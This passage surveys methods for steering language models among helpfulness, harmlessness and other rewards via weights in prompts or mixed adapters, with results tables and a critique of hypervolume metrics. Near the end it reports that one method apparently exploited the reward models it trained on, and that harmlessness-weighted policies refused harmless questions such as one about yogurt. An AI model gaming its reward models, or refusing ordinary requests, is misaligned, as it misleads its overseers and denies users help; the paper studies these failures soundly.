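| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

Plain reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt often got the order wrong. More surprisingly, the penalty meant to provide control provided none by itself.

With Llama-2 7B, MOC had a tau of 1.00 on both pairs of rewards, against 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. Rewarded soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, so getting the order right is not hard with two rewards. With three, MOC's average fell to 0.66, still twice that of Rewards-in-Context. The policy also handled weights not used in training, all of which lay between weights that were.

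Even when the front is well ordered, a model can behave oddly at intermediate weights. When asked which superpower it would not want, a MOC model with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness replied by asking which superhero the user would rather be.

### Making the weights recognizable from the response

Xie and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's responses to the same weights varied widely in their rewards, and that the rewards for different weights overlapped heavily. Their method, MI-EPO, favours responses that make the requested weights easier to identify. It does this by increasing the mutual information between the response and the weights w, which is how much reading the response reduces uncertainty about w.

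For each prompt, the program draws the requested weights w and a second set w′, then generates two responses using w. Write L_k for the DPO loss when the response with the higher score on reward k counts as preferred, and let

ρ(y,w) = log(π(y|x,w) / π_ref(y|x,w))

The loss is

w₁L₁ + … + w_N L_N − ½ · Σ log σ( β′ρ(y,w) − β′ρ(y,w′) )

where the last sum runs over the two responses. The program treats ρ(y,w) as a constant when it computes the gradient. The second part of the loss therefore makes a response less likely under the wrong weights, without directly making it more likely under the right ones.

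Recognizability is only a proxy for a good trade-off, since a policy could reveal its weights through an opening phrase that doesn't change any reward. The second set of weights may also be nearly the same as the first, so that a good response for one is also good for the other. These cases probably have a limited effect, because β′ is only 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the DPO losses.

When β′ is zero, MI-EPO reduces to DPO loss weighting, not to MO-ODPO as Xie and colleagues say. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and each of two responses wins on one reward. MO-ODPO labels the response with the higher weighted sum as the winner. Loss weighting instead trains the policy toward an implied 80% preference for the response that wins on the first reward, however large the gaps between the rewards. Some of MI-EPO's advantage may come from this difference.

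The table compares the two methods. Dispersion measures how much rewards vary among responses to the same weights, so lower is steadier.

| Task | Hypervolume, MO-ODPO | Hypervolume, MI-EPO | Dispersion, MO-ODPO | Dispersion, MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two rewards | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Assistant, two rewards | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Assistant, three rewards | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

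MI-EPO had the larger hypervolume every time. It halved the dispersion on the safety task but barely changed it on the other two. With three rewards, an ordinary rewarded soup had lower dispersion (0.36) than either method.

### Training on the weights that the policy serves worst

Lee and colleagues leave the reward objective alone and change which weights the policy trains on. They argue that no fixed distribution can be right, because the difficult weights depend on the rewards and shift as the policy improves. Their method, MAESTRO, solves

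max over π, min over α, of the average of w₁R₁(π) + … + w_N R_N(π)

with w drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, and with w in the policy's prompt. The policy improves its average weighted reward while an adversary, a procedure that adjusts α, shifts the distribution towards weights where that reward is low. If the adversary could choose a single worst w, training would improve only that weighting and then jump to another. A distribution spreads the training over neighbouring weights.

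Each iteration has three steps:

1. **Test the policy.** The program draws weights for 8 prompts, generates a response to each and scores it. It converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the batch that the response beats on that reward. The weighted sum of these numbers is the response's result, S_j. The conversion keeps a reward with a wide numerical range from dominating.
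2. **Update the distribution.** For each reward i, the program averages

(S_j − b) · (log w_ji − m_i)

over the batch to get g_i. Here b is the batch's mean result, w_ji is the weight on reward i for prompt j, and m_i is the mean of log w_i under the current distribution. It then replaces α_i with α_i · exp(−η g_i), where η is 0.1 for two rewards, and keeps the result between 0.001 and 100.
3. **Update the policy.** The program draws weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and generates responses. PPO estimates separately, for each reward, how much better each response was than expected. These estimates are called advantages. The program combines them using w and makes the usual PPO update with a KL penalty.

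As an example of the second step, suppose α is (1, 1), so m_i is −1 for both rewards, and a response with weights (0.9, 0.1) has a result 0.2 below the mean. Since log 0.9 is −0.11 and log 0.1 is −2.30, the response contributes −0.18 to g₁ and +0.26 to g₂. On its own, this would multiply α₁ by 1.018 and α₂ by 0.974, making weights that favour the first reward more common. The same result with weights (0.5, 0.5) would raise both parameters slightly, concentrating the distribution around equal weights.

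Lee and colleagues describe the second step as a heuristic, because a response's result depends on the rest of the batch and the update does not follow the exact gradient of the objective. A larger concern is that a low weighted reward does not necessarily mean the policy is poorly trained. In the medication example, a perfect policy earns 1 at either extreme and 0.5 with equal weights, so the adversary would move towards equal weights even though the policy had nothing left to learn there. Measuring the true shortfall would require finding the best attainable result for every w, which a single conditioned policy is supposed to make unnecessary.

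The adversary still helped in experiments. On Anthropic's assistant data, Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with fixed parameters of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best fixed setting, and MAESTRO covered the same range with better scores at every point. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst and its front collapsed, while MAESTRO beat all three fixed settings.

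The strength of the conflict may explain the reversal. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked pairs of responses the same way 26% of the time, and those for humour and helpfulness did so 38% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When rewards conflict strongly, even a small change in the weights can change which response is best, so a policy benefits from reading the weights even when they are near the middle. When the conflict is weaker, reading the weights may help only when they are more extreme.

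The table gives results on BeaverTails with Llama-2 7B, averaged over five training seeds. The first number in each pair is the hypervolume, and the second is the method's lowest weighted reward across eleven weightings.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 / 0.29 | 5.54 / 0.35 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 / 0.41 | 6.98 / 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 / 0.02 | 4.55 / −0.05 |
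| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 0.76 | 8.87 / 1.08 |

MAESTRO also took the least training time of the methods for which Lee and colleagues reported it. Bone Soup might have done better with its final extrapolation step, which they left out because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. On Reddit summaries, the two methods had nearly the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), and Bone Soup had the better worst-case result across weightings.

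Some fronts collapse because of the rewards rather than the method. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses for all weights. Policies trained separately for each weighting also spread out only slightly, so there was little trade-off to find.

A conditioned policy may also need a weaker KL penalty than an expert. For behaviour that stays the same across all weights, each of the N rewards is scaled by its average weight, which is 1/N under a symmetric distribution, while an expert receives its own reward in full. Dividing the KL coefficient β by N compensates for this. Lee and colleagues got better fronts with a weaker penalty of this kind, but those runs also had a higher KL target, which may explain part of the gain.

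### New rewards through a new prefix

Because the weights and the names of the rewards are both text, a developer can try a trained policy on rewards it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed its prefix to request humour and helpfulness. They also took a policy trained on humour and helpfulness and requested harmlessness and helpfulness. Both policies traced most of a front, covering four to five times the range that the starting model covered with the same prompts. They conclude that MAESTRO teaches a general ability to follow stated preferences.

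The test is easier than it sounds because both pairs include helpfulness. The humour reward gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, so a policy that has learned to be less thorough when the weight on helpfulness falls may score higher on humour without having learned to be funny. The prefix also describes humour as light and playful asides. In a separate test on the original pairs, removing such descriptions narrowed the front, so the results depend partly on the wording. Two pairs with no reward in common would make a stronger test.

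### What averaging over the weights guarantees

Most of these methods train on an objective averaged over sampled weights w. If one set of parameters can be optimal for every w at once, and the sampling distribution gives some probability to every region of weights, maximizing the average makes the policy optimal for almost every w. When all the weights are positive, the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal among those the model can represent. The choice of distribution then affects only how quickly training reaches these policies.

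Without enough capacity, a model can have a high average reward but do badly on a minority of the sampled weights. Suppose a change to the parameters raises the weighted reward by 0.2 for 90% of the sampled weights and lowers it by 0.2 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.16, so the change improves the training objective. It would worsen a worst-case objective if the policy already did worst on that 10%. But optimizing the worst case doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality for every w either, because it can miss improvements at weights where the policy already does comparatively well.

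Lee and colleagues also prove a version for near-optimal policies. If a conditioned policy is within ε of the best weighted reward for every w, it is also within ε of the best worst-case result, for any set of distributions the adversary may choose from. Developers can look for a gap by training separate policies for a few weightings and measuring how far the conditioned policy falls behind them. On the BeaverTails and Anthropic assistant data, MAESTRO matched or beat eleven separate runs, so no large gap appeared. However, the runs it beat were not optimal, which makes the comparison weaker evidence that the gap is small.

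## One model whose adapters are mixed by the weights

A policy that receives its reward weights in the prompt first has to learn what the words mean. The developer can instead apply the weights directly to the parameters by keeping one set of parameters per reward, as in a rewarded soup, and adding the sets together in proportion to w. A rewarded soup mixes the parameters only after training, while joint training mixes them at every step, so the reward models score responses from the mixtures.

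### Training the mixtures

In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) start with N copies of the reference model's parameters, θ₁ to θ_N. For reward weights w, the model uses

θ(w) = (1 − b)(w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N) + b·θ_ref

The number b depends on the strength of the KL penalty, so a user can also choose after training how close the model stays to the reference. To save memory, developers can apply the formula to only some of the parameters, such as the attention layers, and share the rest across all weightings.

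At each step, the program draws a prompt, reward weights and a KL strength at random. It builds the mixture, generates a response and calculates the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning then updates all N copies, each in proportion to its share of the mixture. When b is zero, the formula is the same as for a soup with λ = w, but training optimizes the parameters so that λ = w is a good choice, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did for supervised tasks.

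In the two-parameter example from earlier, the separate experts are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the best compromises lie on a curve far from the line between them. If joint training draws all weights equally often and minimizes the average weighted loss, it puts the two sets of parameters at about (0.64, −0.06) and (1.06, 0.36). The table gives weighted losses with λ = w.

| Reward weights | Separate experts | Jointly trained | Best possible |
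|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average over all weights | 1.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Joint training lowers quality somewhat at the ends of the front but raises it much more in the middle. The first set of parameters no longer gives the best model for the first reward, because it also has to work well in mixtures.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on summarization. For one pair of rewards, their method and prompt conditioning both produced better fronts than a rewarded soup, but their method covered a wider range of trade-offs than prompting. They also proved that mixing separately trained models can be nearly optimal if the best policies for the individual rewards are similar enough, and constructed a case where mixing fails but joint training succeeds.

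*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this kind of design so that the user's input sets how sensitive the model is to risk, instead of the reward weights.

### Weights as singular values

Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, needs much less storage because it puts the weights inside a low-rank adapter. Each weight matrix becomes

W(w) = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s(w₁u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + … + w_N u_{k+N}v_{k+N}ᵀ)

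Each u and v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the rank-1 matrix of all products of an entry of u and an entry of v. The coefficients of these matrices act as singular values, setting how much each matrix contributes. The first k are learned in training and are the same for all users. The other N are the reward weights multiplied by a scale s, which is learned separately for each adapted weight matrix. With two rewards, changing the reward weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) changes only two of these coefficients per adapted weight matrix.

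The scale matters because the learned singular values mostly ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would have dominated them. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all gave much worse fronts.

Like Conditional Language Policy, Panacea draws new weights at each training step. The objective can be a weighted sum of rewards, of DPO losses or of supervised losses. When trained with reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea had a hypervolume of 915 for Llama 1 and 840 for Llama 2, compared with 517 and 519 for rewarded soups. For Llama 1, its front was also better than that of eleven separately trained policies. The lead over soups was much smaller with DPO (0.322 against 0.319, and 0.337 against 0.318).

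In a supervised experiment with ten criteria, including humour, formality and conciseness, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 and the soup's was 0.01. A ten-dimensional volume is a product of ten lengths, so an advantage of only 28% in each length would be enough to produce this twelvefold lead.

Panacea is guaranteed to recover the whole Pareto front only if its policies can represent every distribution over responses and one set of trained parameters reaches the maximum for every w at once. Panacea's parameters move along a straight line as two reward weights change, so every point on that line must be optimal for the corresponding reward weights. No line achieves this in the two-parameter example. A suitable line might exist for a language model, which has far more parameters and may have many equally good settings of them, but the theorem assumes this without proving it.

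### One training step in LambdaMix

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras (2026) introduced in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, gives each reward its own adapter:

W(w) = W₀ + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_N B_N A_N)

Here r is the rank of each adapter, and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. The experiments used r = 8 and α = 128. The paper writes λ instead of w, because the same vector serves as both the reward weights and the mixing coefficients.

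For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full copy of the parameters takes about 16.8 million numbers per reward, while a LambdaMix adapter takes 65,536. Panacea adds 8,192 per reward to a shared part about as large as one LambdaMix adapter.

A training step works as follows:

1. Choose w and mix the adapters with it.
2. Generate eight responses to each of eight prompts from the mixed model.
3. Score every response on every reward. Within each group of eight responses, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by its standard deviation.
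4. Multiply the standardized scores by w and add them up, then standardize the 64 totals across the whole batch.
5. Update the adapters with GRPO and a KL penalty, so that responses with high totals become more likely under this mixture.

Every adapter with a weight above zero learns from all the rewards, so the helpfulness adapter also learns to combine well with the harmlessness adapter. After 500 updates and 32,000 responses, the developer has one model that accepts any weights w.

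However, the program cycles w through (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one randomly chosen pair instead of drawing it freely. In all four cases, the weights start equal and gradually move towards these values. According to the published formula, the weights moving towards (1, 0) pass (0.99, 0.01) before the fortieth update. For most of training, about half of the updates therefore train one adapter almost entirely on its own reward, as in a soup. A quarter use equal weights, and only the remaining quarter use other mixtures.

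### What standardizing does to the weights

As in GDPO, standardizing each reward separately changes what w means from one prompt to the next. Suppose the weights are equal and a group contains four responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum of raw scores | Weighted sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 0.19 |
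| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | −0.03 |

Response 4 has the highest raw sum, but after standardizing it falls below average and response 3 comes first. The standard deviation is 2.58 for helpfulness and 0.82 for harmlessness, so dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes a point of harmlessness count about three times as much as a point of helpfulness. Equal weights on the standardized rewards are equivalent to weights of (0.24, 0.76) on the raw rewards in this group, and this ratio can change for the same prompt later in training.

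A user who chooses w therefore sets how much a typical difference in one reward counts against a typical difference in the other. The varying raw weights weaken the usual argument for Pareto-optimality. If the rewards trade off at different rates on different prompts, the model could improve both averages by giving up some harmlessness on one prompt and gaining more of it on another.

Standardizing also makes rare failures count for more. If four of eight answers to a maths problem are wrong, each wrong answer gets a standardized score of −0.94. If only one is wrong, it gets −2.47.

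### Results on three tasks

Karouzos and Aletras trained four models to be helpful and harmless, using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They tested eleven weightings on 1,354 other prompts.

The second task combined school maths problems with two instructions about the form of the answer, such as using no commas or at most 40 words. The rewards measured whether the answer was correct and what share of the instructions it followed. In the third task, models rewrote online comments to remove clues about the writer, such as their age or occupation, while keeping the wording.

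The table gives hypervolumes. The "averaged experts" are soups of two adapters. HoE is a routing method from *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026).

| Task and model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix, not standardized | Prompt conditioning | Averaged experts | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7030 | 0.4402 | 0.6239 | 0.7844 |
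| Assistant, Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7678 | 0.7466 | 0.7373 | 0.7580 |
| Assistant, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.8481 | 0.7760 | 0.7426 | 0.7602 |
| Assistant, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.8271 | 0.7962 | 0.7479 | 0.7657 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.4039 | 0.4136 | 0.5581 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 | 0.5335 | 0.5929 | 0.5812 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 | 0.5217 | 0.6853 | 0.6862 |
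| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 | 0.5722 | 0.7964 | 0.8233 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4378 | 0.3318 | 0.4193 | 0.4293 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.4552 | 0.3529 | 0.3598 | 0.3681 |

LambdaMix also responded much more strongly to the weights than prompt conditioning did. On the assistant task with Qwen3.5-9B, its average helpfulness varied by 1.931 across the eleven weightings and its average harmlessness by 1.982, compared with 0.300 and 0.379 for prompt conditioning. Raising the weight on a reward lowered that reward's average score once in the series with LambdaMix and five times with prompt conditioning.

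Individual answers follow the weights less consistently. When a user asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model refused with all the weight on harmlessness (harmlessness score 10.6), explained false scarcity with equal weights (5.8), and described misleading price comparisons with all the weight on helpfulness (7.8). Equal weights therefore gave the least harmless answer by this score.

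On the maths task, raising the weight on accuracy from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 47% to 95% but reduced the share of instructions it followed from 98% to 75%. HoE covered a wider range of accuracy (77 percentage points, compared with 48), but most of the extra range came from less accurate models.

Standardizing raised the hypervolume for all four models on the assistant task, for two of the four on maths, and for neither of the two on rewriting. The maths scores already lie between 0 and 1, so there was less need to put them on a common scale.

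The rewriting results are the weakest evidence for the method. The test set has only 111 comments, and on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix beat HoE only without standardizing. The model that judged whether a comment still contained clues was also part of the training reward. Karouzos and Aletras caution that high scores do not show that the rewrites protect anyone's privacy.

### Varying the mixture and the rewards separately

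To find out why joint training works, Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen3.5-9B with the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at (0.5, 0.5). They then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures. The table gives results for the assistant task.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
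| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Users had almost no control when only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights varied. On maths, the hypervolume was 0.810 when both varied, 0.662 when only the mixture did and 0.632 when only the reward weights did. On rewriting, it fell from 0.386 when both varied to 0.324 when either varied alone.

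The narrow ranges are expected from the design. All mixtures train towards the same balance if the reward weights are fixed, and both adapters always contribute equally if the mixture is fixed. Nothing connects the first adapter with the first reward in either case. The ablation therefore confirms that w has to control both the reward weights and the mixture, but it doesn't separate the benefit of joint training from that of having one adapter per reward. Averaged experts also connect each adapter with a reward, and they would be a better comparison if they matched LambdaMix in every other respect.

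The model in the last row was trained for a single balance of rewards and offers almost no control, yet its hypervolume of 0.8203 is higher than that of any rival method, including prompt conditioning at 0.7760. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over prompt conditioning must therefore come from something other than varying the weights.

Initialization could be one such cause. LambdaMix fills its A matrices with random numbers of magnitude up to 0.35, typically about ten times as large as the starting numbers in the Panacea baseline. The default learning rate was one millionth, so an adapter that starts with larger numbers can change the model's output much more in 500 updates. Panacea's singular values start at zero, and at that learning rate they could hardly grow beyond about 0.0005. Panacea's hypervolume was 0.691, against 0.685 for the untrained model, so it learned very little. This is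 probably a poor test of Panacea, which did much better in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

Karouzos and Aletras also didn't compare LambdaMix with the most similar method, the version of Conditional Language Policy that mixes parameters. They compared it with the prompt-based version instead.

### Routing among experts

Li and colleagues object that one model trained for all weightings becomes a "jack-of-all-trades". They argue that at weights of (0.5, 0.5), it can't match an expert trained only for those weights. HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts) therefore keeps several specialized adapters frozen and learns when to use each.

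The adapters come from existing models. For each reward, Li and colleagues take a model already trained on it, subtract the starting model's parameters and compress the difference into a low-rank adapter. They also merge these differences into adapters for mixed weights such as (0.5, 0.5), which takes no training. They then train routers, small layers inside the model that read its internal state at each token and decide how much each adapter contributes:

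output = W₀x + λ₁(x)B₁A₁x + … + λ_M(x)B_M A_M x

Here x is the internal state and M is the number of adapters. LambdaMix keeps the mixing coefficients equal to w for the whole response, while HoE lets them change between tokens and layers.

HoE trains each router for one fixed weighting, using a form of Chebyshev scalarization. When a user asks for other weights, HoE combines the nearest experts. For example, to get weights of (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, HoE can give 2/9 to an expert for (1, 0, 0), 4/9 to one for (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 3/9 to one for equal weights. The weighted average of the three experts' weightings equals the requested weights.

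In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggests telling her so. With nearly equal weights, it suggests saying "I think you look beautiful without makeup". The helpfulness adapter contributes most to the opening words of that reply, and the harmlessness and humour adapters contribute more to the compliment.

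Li and colleagues tested seven pairs of rewards. HoE's front dominated those of rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding in every pair, and it did better than Rewards-in-Context in five. Adding one merged adapter extended the front considerably near that adapter's weights, but further adapters helped less. Routers gave smaller gains but used far fewer parameters.

HoE beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, on both the assistant and maths tasks. Olmo had the most room to improve, with the lowest hypervolume of the four models before training (0.367 on the assistant task, against 0.62 to 0.70 for the others). HoE also trained on 96,000 responses, three times as many as LambdaMix. Its advantage on Olmo may come more from this additional training than from the routing, though the additional training did not help HoE on the Qwen models.

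Routing also makes the model harder to serve, because HoE's coefficients depend on the text and its adapters therefore have to stay separate. With LambdaMix, a provider can merge the adapters into the base model once a user has chosen w, and the result runs like an ordinary model.

### Adding a reward later

For two rewards, a soup needs two training runs and LambdaMix needs one. Both store the same number of adapter parameters, 13.2 million for Qwen3.5-9B. But a soup is easier to extend. To add humour to helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer only has to train a humour expert.

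Joint training needs all the reward models at once. A developer could add a third adapter to LambdaMix, and the old mixtures would still work as long as the new weight was zero. But the first two adapters would not have been trained in mixtures with the third. Freezing them and training only the new one would keep the existing behaviour but lose some of the benefit of joint training. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two rewards at a time, so it is unknown how well this would work.

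The developer could also start training again with all three rewards. This may take no more computation than training one humour expert, since a LambdaMix run used as many responses as a single expert's run, though three rewards might need longer training. The larger drawback is that every policy changes. Someone who had settled on equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness would get a different model at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the provider would have to repeat its tests.

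HoE is in between. Li and colleagues say that developers can add objectives without retraining existing experts, which is true of the adapters. But the existing routers were trained to choose only among the old adapters, so developers would probably need new routers to get good trade-offs that involve the new reward.

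## How fronts are measured and why published rankings disagree

Most comparisons rank methods by hypervolume, a single number for a whole front. This number depends on a reference point that each research team chooses, and it does not measure whether the weights w control the policy. Teams also use different models, training settings and versions of each other's methods, so a method that wins in one paper can rank near the bottom in another.

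### Hypervolume and its reference point

With two rewards, each policy covers the rectangle between its expected rewards and a reference point, which should be worse than any policy of interest. The hypervolume of a set of policies is the total area that their rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Take policies A (0.90, 0.25), B (0.65, 0.48) and C (0.55, 0.52) from the first section, with (0, 0) as the reference point. A covers 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. B adds 0.65 × (0.48 − 0.25) = 0.1495, and C adds 0.55 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 0.022. The hypervolume is 0.3965. Policy D would add nothing, because B dominates it.

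If every point on one front is dominated by a point on another, the second front has the larger hypervolume for any reference point below both. When neither front is better everywhere, the ranking can depend on the reference point. For example, one developer might offer the two extremes, A and C, while another offers only the compromise, B.

| Reference point | A and C | B alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3735 | 0.3120 |
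| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.0335 | 0.0420 |

A is only 0.05 above the second reference point on harmlessness, so its rectangle is thin despite its high helpfulness. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) explains that a reference point favours extreme policies when it is distant and compromises when it is near.

Published rules for choosing the reference point can lead to opposite rankings. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it below the front's lowest score on each reward, by a tenth of the front's range. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests placing it lower, by the full range, if the decision maker prefers extreme solutions. For A, B and C, the first rule gives (0.515, 0.223), and B ranks higher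 with a hypervolume of 0.035, against 0.020 for A and C together. The second gives (0.20, −0.02), and B ranks lower, with 0.225 against 0.284.

Lee and colleagues use the first rule, but take the lowest scores over all the methods they compare, so one very poor baseline moves the reference point for every method. Karouzos and Aletras rescale their assistant scores so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1, then measure from (0, 0). On that scale the untrained Qwen3.5-9B has a hypervolume of 0.685, more than three quarters of LambdaMix's 0.8735. From a reference point just below the untrained model, the same improvement would be many times larger as a percentage. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, uses the starting model's scores as the reference point for its main results and scores from early in training for other analyses. Percentage gains in hypervolume from different papers are therefore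 not comparable.

Hypervolume also grows with the number of policies tested. Choosing between A and C by coin toss gives expected rewards of (0.725, 0.385) and takes no additional training. Adding this mixed policy to A and C raises their hypervolume to 0.3971, slightly more than adding B does, even though B lies above the line between A and C.

### Measuring control

Hypervolume takes no account of which weights produced which point. Other measures do, or at least test whether the weights have any effect:

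- The score range is the difference between a reward's highest and lowest average score across the weightings.
- A reversal occurs when a reward's average score falls between two neighbouring weightings although its weight rises.
- The inner product is the weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N, calculated with the weights that the policy received and averaged over the weightings.
- The score at the worst-served weighting is the lowest of those weighted sums.

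Suppose one conditioned policy behaves like A at weights (1, 0), like B at (0.5, 0.5) and like C at (0, 1). A second policy has A and C the wrong way round, and a third behaves like B at all weights.

| Measure | Right way round | Wrong way round | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.312 |
| Range of helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Reversals, both rewards | 0 | 4 | 0 |
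| Inner product | 0.662 | 0.455 | 0.565 |
| Worst-served weighting | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The third policy offers no control, yet it has no reversals and does almost as well as the first at its worst-served weighting. In a real experiment, small fluctuations would cause such a policy to have reversals in about half of the steps between weightings. In Karouzos and Aletras's assistant task, which had eleven weightings and therefore ten steps, LambdaMix had no reversals, while prompt conditioning on Olmo 3 7B had five on each reward, about as many as chance would produce.

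A wide score range can mean just that some settings are bad. Karouzos and Aletras also tested task arithmetic, which adds a chosen fraction of each expert's parameter changes to the starting model. On Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness varied by 0.89 across 25 settings, about three times as much as with prompt conditioning. But those settings included the untrained model, and all but one of the 25 were dominated by another setting.

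A method can have a high inner product despite poor results at some weightings if its results at others are very good. On Reddit summaries, Panacea had the highest inner product of the five methods that Lee and colleagues measured (0.670), but the lowest hypervolume (0.790) and the lowest score at its worst-served weighting (−0.618). They also report the gap between the best- and worst-served weightings, and warn that a small gap may mean a policy ignores the weights. In the example above, the policy that always behaves like B has the smallest gap.

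### Cost and unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues also compared training costs for Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the rewards.

| Method | GPU hours | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate runs | 101.94 | not reported |
| Rewarded soup | 18.53 | 0.98 |
| Bone Soup | at least 18.78 | 1.12 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 0.83 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.77 |
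| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.32 |

For the reinforcement learning methods, the differences mostly reflect the number of runs. The eleven separate runs and the two runs for a soup both average 9.27 hours per run, and MAESTRO needs one run. The figures don't seem to include the search for good settings, which can easily take several more runs.

All of these methods trained on the same reward models that later scored them, so a method could do well by exploiting the models' errors. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored their existing helpfulness and harmlessness responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's assistant data, and the order of the leading methods did not change. However, the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context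 had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, which is plausible because it puts those scores in its prompts.

The test also exposed a flaw in one of the original reward models. On Anthropic's data, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. As a result, all the methods got worse on both rewards at that end of the front under the new models. BeaverTails is a cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and a refusal is often the right answer.

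### Two papers on prompt conditioning

Two papers from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether writing the weights in the prompt works. Lee and colleagues got their best fronts this way, with MAESTRO. Karouzos and Aletras found that prompt conditioning barely changed a model's behaviour, while LambdaMix, which mixes adapters, changed it much more. The two papers' experiments differed in almost every respect.

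| | Lee and colleagues | Karouzos and Aletras |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-2-7B | Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models (4B to 27B) |
| Algorithm | PPO, four passes over each batch | GRPO, one pass |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Weights in training | a new draw for each prompt | four weightings in rotation (LambdaMix) |
| Rewards | weighted sum of raw scores | each reward standardized first |
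| Weights in the prompt | percentages, with a description of each reward | labels such as "pku_helpfulness", with no description |

The training settings probably explain much of the disagreement on the assistant task. Karouzos and Aletras also trained five separate policies for different weightings, without putting the weights in the prompt. With the same standardized rewards on Qwen3.5-9B, these policies differed by only 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.63 on harmlessness. Prompt conditioning covered about 60% to 67% of those ranges. Most of the narrowness must therefore come from something other than the prompt, and the low learning rate is an obvious candidate. LambdaMix moved much further at the same learning rate, but its adapters may have had larger initial values.

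This explanation does not hold for the maths task, where the separate policies differed by 25 percentage points in accuracy and 18 in following instructions, but prompt conditioning produced differences of only 3 and 2. The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. It states that the model "MUST follow" the instructions about form, even when their weight is zero, and labels that reward "ifeval_constraint". A method that changes the parameters can learn to override this wording, but a prompt-conditioned model has to resolve the conflict between the wording and the weight. MAESTRO's fronts also depended partly on its descriptions of the rewards.

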